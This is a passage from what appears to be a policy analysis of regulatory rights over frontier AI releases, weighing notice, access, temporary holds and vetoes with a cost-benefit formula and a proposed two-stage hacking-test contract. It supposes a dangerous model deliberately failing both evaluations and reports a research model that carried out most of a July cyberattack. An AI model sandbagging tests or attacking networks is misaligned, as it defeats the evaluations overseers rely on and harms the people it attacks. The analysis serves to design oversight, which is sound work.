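| Notice | Learn of a result or incident | Paperwork | Incident reports under SB 53 |
| Access | Test the model itself | Staff time and exposure of secrets | The 30 days of access under Executive Order 14409 |
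| Short delay | Hold back a launch for a fixed period | Some lost sales and perhaps a lost lead | A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, for up to 45 days |
| Veto on wider release | Keep the model with its existing users | Most of the market | The government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, if it had been binding |
| Full control | Decide on release, restrictions and withdrawal | Potentially the whole product | The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in practice |

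A right that costs little and is easy to reverse needs less evidence to justify it. Suppose that a right costs C when the model is safe and prevents a fraction s of the loss L when the model is dangerous. The counterparty should have it when the chance of danger, p, satisfies

p > C / (C + sL)

In the earlier illustration, full control was worthwhile only if the chance of danger was above 4.8 per cent. Releasing a dangerous model counted as a loss of 100. Assuming a three-week delay is a loss of 0.2 on the same scale and lets software companies fix enough flaws to prevent a fifth of the harm, it is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 1 per cent.

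OpenAI applies similar reasoning inside the company. If its monitoring raises a highest-priority alert about a model and staff can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A brief pause does little harm, so OpenAI doesn't wait for proof that the problem is real.

Weaker rights, such as notice and access, also help with what the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls an evidence dilemma. Governments may entrench bad policies if they act early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Notice and access produce evidence without committing anyone to a final decision.

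But weaker rights can become an excuse for doing nothing. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. Access alone has an s of zero in the formula, because inspecting a dangerous model doesn't make it safer. Access gets its value from the stronger right that an adverse finding can trigger.

### Races and emergency powers

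Developers may object that even a short delay is expensive when several companies are racing to release similar models. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work, days after Anthropic insisted it didn't need to slow down. This could put the companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. If the race made the three-week delay ten times as costly, the chance of danger needed to justify it would rise from about 1 to 9 per cent.

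OpenAI's experience suggests that a delay doesn't have to be ruinous. The company says its stricter security rules caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. This is one case, and OpenAI chose the delay itself. A regulator could shorten the delay by inspecting models while the developer finishes its own launch work. A rule that delays every developer at the same threshold would also reduce the disadvantage of stopping alone, although it wouldn't bind foreign competitors, who might take less care.

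A temporary power may also become permanent. An official who lets a hold expire may take the blame for a later attack, while few people will notice the benefits lost when a product is never released. The June suspension had no fixed end date, and Anthropic's promise of earlier government access outlasted it. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reproduces a Californian announcement of measures that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, but the announcement sets no time limit.

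The contract can make a hold expire automatically unless the regulator confirms the danger, and can limit the total number of days each model spends on hold. Days should count toward these limits only while inspectors have the access they need, or the developer could withhold access until the hold expires. These limits can't make every right reversible. An inspector cannot unlearn how a model works, so the contract should confine inspections to secure facilities or sealed hardware.

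### Inspecting first and deciding later

A two-stage contract would let a weak result lead to an inspection and require a much stronger one to move the release decision. It might work as follows:

1. The developer runs a 50-task hacking test. If the model passes at least 20 tasks, the regulator gains the right to inspect it and hold back the launch for up to three weeks.
2. The regulator runs 500 fresh tasks with its own harness and elicitation. It gains deployment authority only if the model passes at least 250 and it confirms the finding in writing. Otherwise the hold ends and the developer decides.

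The developer could still ask a named expert to check the finding, since the regulator would otherwise be judging its own claim.

Suppose that 100 models go through this process. Sixty are weak and pass 20 per cent of tasks in the long run, 30 are safe but pass 45 per cent, and 10 are dangerous and pass 55 per cent. On average, the results would be:

| Models | Inspected | Release decision moves | Developer keeps the decision |
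|---|---|---|---|
| 60 weak | Almost none | None | 60 |
| 30 safe but close to the threshold | 24 | 0.3 | 29.7 |
| 10 dangerous | 9.9 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

If a safe model passes 27 of the first 50 tasks by luck, the result here is an inspection. Under the earlier single test, which had a threshold of 25, the developer would have lost control over deployment. The model has only a 1.4 per cent chance of reaching the threshold on the regulator's larger test, so the developer probably loses three weeks at most.

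The single test would have missed a dangerous model that passes only 22 of the first 50. Under this contract, that score is high enough for an inspection, and the larger test then has about a 99 per cent chance of confirming the danger.

The first test may not be worth having if inspections also require few resources. By the earlier measure, counting each inspection as a loss of 0.2, the two-stage process has an expected loss of about 0.31 per model, compared with about 0.33 for inspecting every model and about 2.4 for the single 50-task test. When only a few leading models appear each year, inspecting all of them might be simpler and could be done without relying on the developer's first score.

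Otherwise, the design depends on that score. If the developer stops each attempt at 10 million tokens, a dangerous model may pass only 12 tasks, and the regulator never gets to test it. Random inspections would catch some of these models. The contract could also allow an inspection after an incident, a missed filing or a large increase in training compute. These signals are too weak to justify transferring control, but they would be good reasons to inspect. A trigger on June 27 would have let inspectors into OpenAI two weeks before the attack, though they might have agreed with the staff who saw no need to stop.

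A second test cannot correct an error that it shares with the first. If one dangerous model in ten deliberately fails both tests, the number missed rises from about 0.2 to 1.2 in every ten. Shared errors can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that can only defeat networks without security staff may pass both tests if neither replica has any, and the extra 450 tasks would only measure its ability against such networks more precisely.

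The design also does nothing about harm before release. The research model that carried out most of the July attack was never meant for the public. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a threshold based on size would probably have treated the two alike, even though OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents. To prevent an attack like that, the regulator would need a right over training and internal use, and a trigger that could operate before anyone ran the full test.
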